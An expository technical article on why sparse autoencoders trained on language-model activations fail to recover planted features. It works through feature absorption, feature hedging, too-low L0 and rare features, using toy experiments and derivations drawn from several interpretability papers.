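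$$\begin{aligned} g_1&=\tfrac12(f_1+f_2+f_3+f_4), & g_2&=\tfrac12(f_1+f_2-f_3-f_4),\\ g_3&=\tfrac12(f_1-f_2+f_3-f_4), & g_4&=\tfrac12(f_1-f_2-f_3+f_4). \end{aligned}$$

Then $f_1+f_2 = g_1+g_2$, $f_1-f_2 = g_3+g_4$ and $f_3+f_4 = g_1-g_2$. Every other sample is also a sum or difference of two of the $g$ directions. The two dictionaries therefore explain the data equally well and equally sparsely, although each $g$ direction is a mixture of all four features. No amount of data would reveal which dictionary was planted. The features here are equally common and none is nested, so kinds of dependence other than hierarchy can also make the true features unrecoverable.

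Their main result is more encouraging, because it shows that recovery still works when an adversary chooses which features fire in almost all the samples, as long as a small share of the samples contain randomly chosen features. Those random samples separate features that usually occur together. Nesting rules them out, since random combinations would sometimes include "dog" without "animal".

### Why absorption lowers the loss

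A failed guarantee shows only that recovery might fail. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes a more specific argument about SAEs and introduces the term "feature absorption". In its example, a latent for "starts with S" doesn't fire on the word "short". A latent for "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction.

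Their proof considers a parent and a child with perpendicular directions $f_P$ and $f_C$ of length one. Each feature has the value 1 when it fires, and the child fires only with its parent. The SAE has a ReLU, no bias terms and an L1 penalty. One latent is for the parent and another for the child, and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
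| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent's latent | $f_P-\delta f_C$ | $f_P$ |
| Child's latent | $f_C$ | $f_C+\delta f_P$ |

At $\delta=0$, each latent matches its feature. At $\delta=1$, absorption is complete. To see what happens in between, multiply each possible activation by the encoder directions and add up the decoder directions:

- If neither feature fires, both latents are at 0 and so is the output.
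- If only the parent fires, $x=f_P$. The parent's latent has the value 1, the child's has 0, and the output is $f_P$.
- If both fire, $x=f_P+f_C$. The child's latent has the value 1. The parent's latent has the value $1-\delta$, because the encoder subtracts $\delta$ when the child is present. The output is $(1-\delta)f_P+(f_C+\delta f_P)=f_P+f_C$.

The amount that the parent's latent loses is exactly the amount that the child's latent adds. The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every $\delta$, and only the sparsity penalty can tell the solutions apart. Write $p_{11}$ for the probability that both features fire and $p_{10}$ for the probability that only the parent does. The two latents add up to $2-\delta$ in the first case and to 1 in the second, so their average total is

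$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10} .$$

This falls at a rate of $p_{11}$ as $\delta$ rises. For the earlier nested pair, with a parent on 25% of samples and a child on 5%, $p_{11}=0.05$ and $p_{10}=0.20$, so it falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption. Any positive penalty $\lambda$, however small, makes the absorbed solution better.

At $\delta=1$, the proof gives the child's decoder direction length $\sqrt2$, but researchers who use an L1 penalty normally hold decoder directions at length one. The child's latent then has to take the value 1.41 to produce the same output, and the L1 penalty falls only to 0.27. The conclusion still holds, and in one respect it becomes stronger. The length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths, so if decoder directions have length one and there is no bias, the latent values on any perfectly reconstructed sample must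 add up to at least the length of the activation. That length is 1 for $f_P$ and 1.41 for $f_P+f_C$. Complete absorption reaches the minimum in both cases, so no other set of latents that reconstructs these samples perfectly can have a lower L1 penalty.

Limiting the number of active latents in an SAE creates a similar incentive, but only for complete absorption. With this pair, an average of 0.30 latents fire for any $\delta$ below 1 and 0.25 fire at $\delta=1$, because the parent latent no longer fires when the child does. A TopK SAE can then use the parent's place for another feature.

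Only some of the usual scores reflect this error. Explained variance is 1 with or without absorption. The parent's feature recovery is also 1, because its decoder direction is still exactly $f_P$. However, its latent misses a fifth of the samples on which the parent fires, which lowers recall to 0.80 and F1 to 0.89, while precision stays at 1. The child's latent fires on exactly the right samples, but its feature recovery is only 0.71 because its decoder direction lies midway between the two features.

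The argument also assumes that features fire at a constant strength. If the parent's strength varies, the child's latent still adds a fixed amount $\delta$ of the parent's direction. When the parent is weaker than $\delta$, the reconstruction contains too much of that direction, and the parent's latent can't go negative to correct it. This error counts against complete absorption during training, and Chanin and colleagues found partial absorption when they varied the parent's strength in toy data.

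### What happens if the child sometimes fires alone

Chanin and colleagues prove their result only for strict nesting. The same family of solutions shows how the incentive changes when the child sometimes fires without its parent, although this calculation isn't in their paper.

Let $p_{01}$ be the probability that only the child fires. On those samples $x=f_C$. The parent's latent is at 0, the child's is at 1, and the output is $f_C+\delta f_P$, which contains an unwanted piece of the parent. The squared error is $\delta^2$. The total loss is then

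$$p_{01}\,\delta^2+\lambda\big[p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}+p_{01}\big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives the best degree of absorption:

$$\delta^*=\frac{\lambda\,p_{11}}{2\,p_{01}},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The samples with the child alone hold absorption back, and the samples with both features push it up.

For the independent pair, $p_{11}=0.0125$ and $p_{01}=0.0375$, so $\delta^*=\lambda/6$. The toy experiments of Chanin and colleagues used a penalty of $\lambda=0.00003$, which makes $\delta^*$ about five millionths. For independent features in general, the child's frequency cancels and $\delta^*=\lambda p_P/(2(1-p_P))$, where $p_P$ is the parent's firing probability. With all features at 0.625%, as in the toy data of Korznikov and colleagues, $\delta^*$ is only about $0.003\lambda$. As $p_{01}$ approaches zero, by contrast, $\delta^*$ rises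 until it reaches 1. Training on independent toy data therefore creates almost no incentive for this kind of absorption, so good performance on such data doesn't show that an SAE can resist it.

The formula holds only within the family of solutions in the proof, and it explains the direction of the effect far better than its size. In one toy run, Chanin and colleagues let the child fire alone on 5% of its appearances. The formula gives $\delta^*=9.5\lambda$, or about 0.0003, but in the trained SAE the parent's latent fell to 0.67 when the child was present. That is a $\delta$ of about 0.33, more than a thousand times larger. Possible reasons are that a real SAE has bias terms and can adjust all its encoder weights, and that training may not reach the lowest possible loss. In practice, absorption occurs even with many more exceptions than the formula allows, so features that are only approximately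 nested are also at risk.

An SAE with latents to spare can have an incentive to merge features even when they are independent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, give the example of an SAE that learns a "red triangle" latent in addition to "red" and "triangle", so that one latent fires instead of two when both features are present. This helps little in Korznikov and colleagues' data, where any particular pair of features occurs together so rarely that a latent for it would almost never be useful.

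### Hedging when latents are too few

So far, each feature has had its own latent. SAEs trained on language models are almost certainly too narrow for that, which leads to a different error that Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging, in which a latent for one feature mixes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty.

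Suppose an SAE has a single latent for a parent and its child. The parent fires alone on 30% of samples and together with the child on 10%, so the child is present on a quarter of the parent's samples. If the latent adds only $f_P$ when the parent fires, the average squared error on those samples is 0.25, all from the missing child. If it adds $f_P+0.25f_C$ every time instead, the average falls to 0.19, because the error rises a little on the three quarters of samples without the child and drops much more on the rest.

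Correlated features that aren't nested need a more general argument. The loss curves in *Feature Hedging* show the effect numerically, but a linear approximation, which the paper doesn't use, gives a simple formula for it. Ignore the ReLU and the sparsity penalty, and let the latent's encoder and decoder share one direction $u$ of length one. The best bias is the average activation $\mu$, so the reconstruction is

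$$\hat{x}=\mu+u\,u^\top(x-\mu).$$

If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2=\operatorname{tr}\Sigma-u^\top\Sigma\,u .$$

The first term is the total variance, which doesn't depend on $u$. The error is therefore smallest when $u$ captures as much variance as possible, which makes it the leading eigenvector of $\Sigma$. For two perpendicular features with variances $\sigma_1^2>\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $c$, this eigenvector lies at an angle $\theta$ from the first feature, where

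$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2c}{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}.$$

If the covariance is zero, the angle is zero too, and the latent points exactly along the more variable feature. A positive covariance tilts the latent towards the second feature, and a negative one tilts it away.

In the example, the parent fires on 40% of samples and the child on 10%. Their variances are $0.4\times0.6=0.24$ and $0.1\times0.9=0.09$, and their covariance is $0.10-0.4\times0.1=0.06$. This gives $\tan 2\theta=0.8$ and $\theta\approx19$ degrees, so the child's component of the latent's direction is about 0.35 times the parent's.

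The approximation agrees surprisingly well with a trained SAE. For a parent active on 25% of samples and a nested child active on 5%, it predicts a share of 0.25, and Chanin and colleagues measured about a quarter in a toy run. It also explains their result with independent features, where the latent was correct but the decoder bias had learned the direction of the untracked feature with a size of 0.2. This is the feature's average value, which equals its firing probability.

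If two features have the same frequency and variance, the formula's denominator is zero, and any positive covariance puts the latent midway between them. If the covariance is also zero, every direction gives the same error. In the standard toy recipe, then, reconstruction error alone does not favor a true feature over a mixture in a narrow linear model, and any preference has to come from the ReLU or the sparsity penalty.

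The sparsity penalty can prevent some hedging but not all of it. If two features are correlated but not nested, a latent for the first that includes some of the second will also fire on samples that contain only the second. A strong enough L1 penalty can prevent this mixing. A nested child never appears without its parent, so mixing it into the parent's latent doesn't make that latent fire more often, and the penalty doesn't discourage it. The penalty also doesn't discourage hedging between negatively correlated features, because the latent then contains a negative amount of the second feature, which can't make it fire more.

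Once an SAE has a latent for each of two correlated features, it can reconstruct every sample without mixing them, so training no longer rewards mixing. In toy experiments by Chanin and colleagues, an SAE with two latents recovered both features perfectly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. Correlation without nesting is therefore harmful mainly when there are too few latents. Adding a latent does not solve the problem for a nested pair, because the extra latent makes absorption possible.

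Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the encoder direction of the parent's latent, and absorption subtracts some. Narrowing an SAE reduces absorption but increases hedging, and widening it does the opposite.

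## Experiments with a handful of features: adding nesting and correlation

The calculations above identify which latents would have the lowest loss, but training doesn't always find them. To see what it does find, researchers have trained SAEs on two to fifty planted features, changing one assumption of the standard recipe at a time. Most of these experiments use perpendicular features, and fewer features than dimensions, so there is no superposition and interference between features can't explain the failures.

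### Nesting one pair

Chanin and colleagues generated data from four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space, each with the value 1 when it fired. One fired on 25% of samples and the other three on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty, using 100 million samples. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent for each feature and no mixing between features.

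In the next experiment, one of the rarer features fired only when the common one did, still on 5% of samples. The latents for the other two features stayed perfect, but the nested pair showed complete absorption, as expected from the proof. The frequencies, the number of latents and the penalty were unchanged, so the nesting must have caused the absorption.

Two further experiments made the pair more realistic. One varied the parent's strength from sample to sample. The other kept strengths fixed but had the child fire without its parent on 5% of its appearances. The table gives the features' values on some samples, along with the values of the latents that tracked them.

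| Experiment | Parent feature | Child feature | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes fires alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the first experiment, the SAE's latent for the child has the value 1.27 and supplies 1.00 of the child's direction. If decoder directions have length one, it must also supply 0.78 of the parent's direction. The parent's latent adds whatever is missing, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75, the child's latent already supplies slightly too much, and the parent's latent switches off. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. Its L1 penalty is slightly higher than that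 of complete absorption, but much lower than that of giving each feature its own clean latent.

Partial absorption is easy to miss if one only checks whether a latent fires. A parent's latent at 0.22 still counts as firing, so recall and F1 drop only on samples where the parent is weak. But anyone using the latent's value to measure the parent's strength would be wrong on every sample with the child.

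Absorption was milder when the child feature sometimes fired without its parent. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a forum post from October 2024, reports that absorption under such imperfect nesting depends on how strong the sparsity penalty is, as the formula for $\delta^*$ predicts.

### Absorption without an L1 penalty

BatchTopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in one too. They used twelve perpendicular features, because in a very small toy model $k$ is easily too large for the SAE to learn the right features. Ten features fired independently with probability 0.15. The other two were a parent, which fired on 40% of samples, and its child, which fired on 60% of those, or 24% of all samples. They set $k=2$.

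On average, $10\times0.15+0.40+0.24=2.14$ features fire per sample, so an SAE with the correct latents would exceed its limit on active latents. With complete absorption, the parent's latent fires on only 16% of samples and the average falls to 1.90, so the SAE can represent every feature within the limit.

This makes the experiment harder to interpret than the one with four features, because it combines nesting with a $k$ that is slightly too small. Experiments below show that a $k$ smaller than the true number of active features can make latents mix even without nesting. This experiment shows that absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty, but not how much absorption would have occurred with a larger $k$.

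### A fix that depended on the number of latents

The October 2024 post also proposed a tied SAE as a remedy, in which each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. Absorption requires the parent's latent to subtract the child's direction when encoding but not when decoding, so a tied SAE can't produce it in the usual way. Tying solved the problem in the toy experiments.

Tied SAEs worked less well on a real model. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up from December 2024, reports that tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still seemed to suffer from absorption or something similar. The earlier toy experiments had given the SAE exactly one latent per feature. A tied SAE with fewer latents than features failed in the toy setting as well.

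The later work on feature hedging explains why tying doesn't help here. Hedging mixes a second feature into the encoder and the decoder by about the same amount, which a tied SAE can do as easily as an untied one.

### One latent for two features

To isolate hedging, Chanin and colleagues used the smallest possible case, a single latent and two perpendicular features. The first feature fired on 25% of samples in every experiment, and they varied only the rule for when the second fired. The correlations in the table follow from the firing probabilities.

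| Relation | Second fires when first is present | Second fires when first is absent | Correlation | What the latent learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | the first feature only |
| Nested | 20% | never | 0.40 | the first plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.13 | the same mixture, if the L1 penalty is low |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.11 | the first minus some of the second |

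Weak correlations were enough to produce hedging without nesting. When the features were positively correlated, an L1 coefficient of 0.001 left them visibly mixed, and a coefficient of 0.1 removed the mixing. Raising the coefficient didn't help when the features were nested or negatively correlated, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The decoder bias picked up the second feature's direction even in the independent case. Chanin and colleagues suggest thinking of the bias as a feature that is always on. Every other feature fires only when the bias does, so the bias is in effect their parent, and even the standard toy data contains nesting. This does no harm to the latent here, but it means that a decoder bias can contain real feature directions.

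How strongly a latent hedges between a parent and a child also depends on how often they fire together. Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for a tied latent pointing in every direction between the two features. In one case, the parent fired alone on 10% of samples and with the child on 30%. The direction with the lowest loss again lay between the parent and the equal mixture, and an L1 coefficient of 0.1 didn't change this. Without the L1 term, the best angle is about 40 degrees from the parent, close enough to the 45 degrees of an equal mixture that a researcher would have little reason to call the latent the parent's.

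### Correlation with enough latents

Giving each feature its own latent removes the effect of correlation alone, but not the effect of nesting. In the positively correlated case, the SAE with two latents recovered the features correctly even at the low L1 penalty that had caused hedging with one latent.

The nested pair was also more strongly correlated than the other two pairs, at 0.40 compared with only about 0.1. A correlation that strong might have caused trouble even without nesting.

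Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) answer most of this objection with an experiment in *Sparse but Wrong*. They generated data from five perpendicular features, each firing on 40% of samples, and set the correlation between the first feature and each of the others to 0.4. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and the correct L0 recovered all five. The correlation was about as strong as in the nested pair, but the first feature was inactive in more than a third of the samples where each of the others fired.

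The imperfectly nested pair in the earlier experiment has a slightly lower correlation, about 0.37 if the two features kept their frequencies of 25% and 5%, yet partial absorption occurred. The correlation coefficient is therefore a poor guide to the risk of absorption. How often the rarer feature appears without the common one matters more. The comparison isn't exact, because the two experiments used different types of SAE and different frequencies.

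A synthetic data generator that adds correlations between features but no nesting would leave out the condition that causes absorption, and an SAE with enough latents might easily pass a test on that data.

### Balancing absorption against hedging

Absorption and hedging change the encoder direction of the parent's latent in opposite ways, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two effects cancel. They used a Matryoshka SAE, in which the first group of latents must also reconstruct the activations on its own. In their toy version, the first group was a single latent, and a weight $\beta$ set how much its separate reconstruction counted.

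The data had one parent feature, which fired on 25% of samples, and three child features, which each fired on 15% of the samples where the parent fired. Training started from the correct solution, so any change came from the loss.

- With $\beta=0$, the SAE was an ordinary one. The parent's latent developed negative amounts of all three children, as in absorption.
- When the first latent was trained only on its own reconstruction, it gained positive amounts of all three, as in hedging.
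- With $\beta=0.25$, the two effects nearly cancelled, and the SAE was almost perfect.

This success depended on the children being equally common. Chanin and colleagues next made the children fire on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's samples. The best weight they found, about 0.17, still left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one, because each child needs a different weight.

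### Too few active latents

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still fail if too few latents may fire at once. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's five-feature experiment, two features were active on average, and the SAE was correct when its L0 was 2. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with a slightly lower L0 of 1.8, and it moved away from that solution. The latents for the last four features each took on some of the first feature, which was correlated with all four, but none of one another's features.

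Reversing the sign of the correlation made the latents take on a negative amount of the first feature instead. With zero correlation, the latents didn't mix features at all. The mixing got worse as the correlation grew stronger and the L0 fell, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the planted features. The standard recipe therefore hides this failure too, because an SAE with a slightly too low L0 can look perfect on independent features.

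*Sparse but Wrong* proves that reconstruction error causes the mixing. In its simplest example, one feature fires alone on 40% of samples and together with a second on another 40%, and the SAE may use only one latent at a time. If that latent matches the first feature exactly, the SAE misses the second feature every time they fire together, for an average squared error of 0.40. If the latent is a mixture of 60% of the first and 40% of the second, the error falls to 0.154. Because the second feature never fires alone, complete absorption would give no error, with one latent for the first feature and another for the sum of the two.

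The more general version of the proof shows that, when L0 is too low, the correct SAE isn't even a local minimum of the error. It implies that mixing a little of another feature into a latent reduces the error whenever that feature is sometimes active but left out, whether or not the two features are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that the correlation determines the sign of this effect, but in their formula the effect depends on the product of two positive strengths, so it should always be positive. That prediction only partly matches the experiments, in which the trained SAEs showed no mixing for uncorrelated features and negative mixing for negatively correlated ones.

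This is probably because the proof leaves out the bias terms. A bias can account for the average presence of a missing feature, so the latents capture only how that feature varies with the others. The linear approximation for hedging, which included a bias, gave the right sign in all three cases.

A larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with unequal frequencies and random correlations, and an average of 11 features were active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, and those for the most common features were affected most.

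Reconstruction error gave the opposite ranking at low L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand from the planted directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, whose latents were wrong. Researchers often compare SAE designs by reconstruction error at the same L0. A training method that found exactly the true features would lose this comparison whenever L0 was too low.

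The result also depended on whether L0 started above or below its correct value of 11. When L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE learned the correct features. When it rose from 2 to 11, many latents were still wrong even after 5,000 more steps at 11. The low L0 had apparently moved the SAE into a poor local minimum.

The correct L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with 25 latents on the same 50 features, its latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. Feature hedging still occurred at that L0, because half the features had no latent.

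The overall pattern held when feature directions overlapped. In a version with 50 features in 40 dimensions, decoder directions were still least similar to one another near the correct L0. Researchers can measure this similarity without knowing the planted features, so it could in principle help them choose L0 for a language model.

### When the planted features may not be the true ones

All the experiments so far count a mixture as an error because it differs from the features the experimenter planted. An early forum experiment shows that this isn't always fair. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs learn common combinations, such as "green circle", instead of "green" and "circle".

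Each sample had one of two "shapes" and one of two "colours", with all four combinations equally common. A small network compressed the four features into two numbers, placing the two shapes at opposite ends of one axis and the two colours at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. The SAE then had to recover the four directions from these activations.

The SAEs mostly found the diagonals, which correspond to the four combinations of shape and colour. In the first dataset, the shape and the colour always had the same strength. Of five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one had any latent along a planted feature. In the second dataset, the two strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. A few runs found the planted features, but other runs with the same settings found combinations and had a lower loss.

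Anders and colleagues also tried penalizing the cosine similarity between latents, but it didn't help. The four diagonals are at the same angles to one another as the four planted directions, so both sets get the same penalty.

Commenters on the post objected that the SAEs' solutions were not wrong. One argued that the activations contain no information about which directions the experimenters chose, so any rotated set of axes would be equally valid. Another argued that the data favoured axes rotated by 45 degrees. In the first dataset, every activation lies on a diagonal. If both features have strength $A$, the planted directions need latent values that add up to $2A$, while a single latent on the diagonal needs only $1.41A$.

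Anders agreed that the first dataset's true features were not the ones the researchers had meant to plant. Anders also concluded that two sets of mutually exclusive features were not the best way to study combinations.

The objection is weaker for the second dataset. When the strengths vary independently, the activations fill a square whose sides are parallel to the planted axes. The shape and colour coordinates are independent, but the two diagonal coordinates are not, since one must be small when the other is at its largest. The activations therefore contain enough information that a method that looks for independent components could find the planted axes. The SAE doesn't use this information because its L1 penalty rewards something other than independence.

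If we assume perfect reconstruction and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can calculate the average L1 penalty for both sets of directions. This calculation isn't in the post or its comments.

| Dataset | Planted directions | Diagonals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both features present, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Both features present, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Independent strengths, only one feature present on 75% of samples | 0.63 | 0.77 |

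The last row describes a third experiment, in which Anders and colleagues let most samples contain a shape or a colour but not both. SAEs found the planted directions more often than before, but not reliably. The 45-degree objection can't explain the remaining failures, because the planted directions now have the lower penalty and the loss favours them.

In another comment, a reader pointed out that many of the SAEs hadn't even found the solution with the lowest loss, and suspected that SAEs with so few parameters easily get stuck. Anders replied that, in preliminary results, larger SAEs trained on more features seemed to have less of this problem. If so, the results of the third experiment may be due more to the SAEs' very small size than to combinations of features.

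The commenters also disagreed with Anders about whether a rotated set of latents is a problem. One noted that the SAE had found four directions, and that adding and subtracting these could recover the planted ones. Anders doubted that this would be possible in a language model. If an SAE had separate latents for the word "the" in several contexts, it would be hard to work back from them to a single feature for "the", if there is one.

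Two shapes and two colours are also a special case, because there are as many combinations as features. With ten of each, there would be 100 combinations but only 20 features, and each combination would be rare. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to find the planted features there, except perhaps where a particular shape and colour nearly always occur together.

### From causes to rates

A small experiment can identify a cause because the researcher controls everything else. When an SAE recovers the same four features if they are independent but not if they are nested, or when training moves an SAE away from a correct starting point, there is little doubt about the cause. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes the same pattern across toy studies, in which ordinary SAEs generally learn the planted features under favourable conditions and fail in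 specific ways when features form a hierarchy.

Because researchers control the toy data, the size of the failure there can't be used to predict its size in real models. In the first absorption experiment, the parent's latent missed a fifth of the parent's firings because the researchers had made the child accompany the parent a fifth of the time. If they had chosen half, the latent would have missed half. Nobody knows how many children a typical feature in a language model has, how often those children appear alone, or how many features are active on a token.

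Larger sweeps can show how the outcome depends on such choices. *HiPACE* (2026) varied the correlation between children of the same parent, the size of the families and the sparsity across 507 synthetic cases, and its theoretical bound predicted where absorption would occur. But estimating a language model's absorption rate from these results would require knowing the correlations, family sizes and sparsity of that model's features. A more direct method is to choose a property that can be labelled independently, such as a word's first letter, and count how often its latent fails to fire when the property is present.

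## Experiments with thousands of independent features: equal and unequal frequencies

Few of the small experiments involved superposition. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on data with heavy superposition and independent features. They ran the test once with equal firing probabilities and once with very unequal ones, so the results show how frequency affects SAEs when features are not correlated or nested.

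### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues argue that earlier synthetic tests were too easy. The SAEs in those tests typically had about twice as many latents as dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models often have 32 to 256 times as many. Their test used 32 times as many, with feature magnitudes close to 1 and an average of about 20 of the 3,200 features active per sample. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so the wrong width or L0 can't explain the failures.

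In the equal version, every feature fired on 0.625% of samples. In the unequal version, firing probabilities came from a log-uniform distribution between $10^{-5.5}$ and $10^{-1.2}$, which spreads features evenly across orders of magnitude. The most common features fired on about 6% of samples and the rarest on about three in a million, a 20,000-fold difference. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with the closest decoder direction was above 0.8.

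| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 297 of 3,200 (9%) |
| JumpReLU | 3 of 3,200 | 225 of 3,200 (7%) |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

When all features were equally frequent, the TopK SAE recovered almost all of them, while the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. With unequal frequencies, TopK recovered less than half as many features, but the other three improved and recovered some of the most common ones. The Matryoshka SAE recovered slightly more of the moderately common features than BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and missed some of the most common.

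Equal frequencies are therefore not the easy case for every method. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, three of the four SAEs did better with heavy-tailed frequencies, which are more realistic. They say that a more realistic setting than theirs would only be harder, and although they are referring to correlations, their results show that realism doesn't always add difficulty. A researcher who used only the standard recipe would draw two conclusions that are too strong, that TopK has no trouble with superposition and that BatchTopK can't handle it at all.

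### Why independence wasn't enough

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four independent features, and it recovered them perfectly. Those features were perpendicular, so an encoder pointing along one of them gave a reading of exactly zero when only the others were active. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, the features cannot all be perpendicular, so an encoder pointing along one of them can give a nonzero reading when only others are active.

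A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how bad the interference is. Suppose an SAE already has the right answer, with one latent pointing along each feature in both the encoder and the decoder, and all magnitudes are 1. The reading for an active feature is 1 plus interference from the other active features, and the reading for an inactive feature is interference alone. With 20 active features in random directions, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.45. On an average sample, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would read above 1, twice the number of active features. Only about a third of the 20 highest readings would belong to active features.

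So even an SAE with perfect directions would often activate the wrong latents, and training pushes it toward those directions less strongly than it would in an uncrowded space. TopK's 99.9% scores only its directions, so it doesn't show that the right latents activate.

The failing SAEs still reconstructed the data fairly well, with an explained variance of about 0.67 in the equal version and 0.71 in the unequal one. In a space this crowded, almost any directions can reconstruct the data. Among 3,200 random directions, the one closest to a given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it and can remove about 12% of its squared length. Repeating this 20 times, each time with the direction closest to what is left, would explain more than 90% of the variance without using any true features. An SAE does worse because it has to choose all its latents at once, but an explained variance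 of 0.67 is not evidence that it recovered the true features.

Something similar happens with real activations. Korznikov and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with its decoder frozen at random directions, drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. This SAE still reached an explained variance of 0.57, compared with 0.85 for the fully trained SAE.

### Why TopK did so much better

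The size of TopK's advantage is surprising because BatchTopK should have been the better fit. The number of active features varied between samples, usually from about 16 to 24, and BatchTopK can adjust to this, while TopK always keeps 20 latents. Korznikov and colleagues guess that TopK's simpler mechanism is more stable to train.

A theorem suggests another possible reason. In a JumpReLU SAE, or a BatchTopK SAE with its threshold fixed after training, whether a latent fires depends only on the inner product of the activation with that latent's encoder direction. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove that when independent features overlap, this inner product is generally not enough to calculate the exact probability that a feature is present, because that probability also depends on how well other features explain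 the same activation. The theorem doesn't cover TopK SAEs, because whether a latent fires in them also depends on how its value compares with those of the other latents on the same sample.

This separates the four SAEs the same way the results do, since the Matryoshka SAE was built on BatchTopK. But the theorem describes when latents fire, not which directions they learn, and a TopK SAE still ranks the same simple inner products. The theorem doesn't explain a gap between 99.9% and almost nothing.

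TopK has also done well on other independent data. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) embedded 16 equally common features in eight dimensions, with exactly three active in each sample. A TopK SAE with the right width and $k$ reached an MCC of 0.97, while an L1 SAE reached 0.63, a score that may be no better than chance in so few dimensions.

Korznikov and colleagues call the TopK result an artifact of the simplified setting, because on Gemma a TopK SAE with frozen random components scored about as well as a trained one. That comparison casts doubt on the scores, but it doesn't test whether TopK recovers more of Gemma's features than BatchTopK does. Their other synthetic experiment, on SynthSAEBench, suggests the result isn't just an artifact. The features there are correlated and unequally common, yet TopK again did best, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.64 at $k=20$,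 compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three. TopK's advantage is smaller in this less simplified data, but it remains.

### How common a feature has to be

With unequal frequencies, every SAE recovered mainly the most common features. If each SAE recovered exactly the most common ones, a feature would have had to fire on more than about 2.5% of samples for BatchTopK to find it (297 features), about 3% for JumpReLU (225 features), and about 0.09% for TopK.

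In the equal version, each feature fires on 0.625% of samples, well below the cutoffs for BatchTopK and JumpReLU and well above TopK's. The same cutoffs would therefore predict both columns of the table. This is only a consistency check, because a feature's difficulty also depends on what else the SAE has learned. Still, it suggests that TopK's fall from 99.9% to 43% is due less to unequal frequencies themselves than to very rare features. More than three quarters of the features in the unequal data are rarer than those in the equal data.

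The features that TopK missed also matter little for reconstruction. Under the same assumption, the rarest 57% of features account for about 1.4% of firings, and three quarters of samples contain none of them. Independent features with similar magnitudes contribute to the variance roughly in proportion to how often they fire, so an SAE could miss most of the features and lose between one and two percentage points of explained variance. Korznikov and colleagues also attribute SAEs' bias towards frequent features to the reconstruction objective.

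### Would longer training help?

Rare features are also slower to learn. If a feature fires with probability $\rho$, averaging over samples multiplies the gradient for its decoder direction by $\rho$, so rarer features get smaller corrections for the same error. Vafaii and colleagues prove that under plain gradient descent, with the latent values held fixed, the slowest direction takes at least $\rho_{\max}/\rho_{\min}$ times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction. For the unequal data, that ratio is 20,000. Adam, the optimiser that many SAE researchers use, reduces this difference by rescaling the gradients. In a simplified analysis of Zipfian frequencies, Vafaii and colleagues find that the slowdown with Adam is still at least the square root of the ratio, which would be about 140 here.

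Some of the missing features might therefore appear with more training. Korznikov and colleagues report the learning rate and number of training tokens for their language-model SAEs, but not for the synthetic ones. No published reply seems to have repeated the synthetic test with other settings, so it is unclear whether the 43% reflects a limit of TopK or just the settings of one training run.

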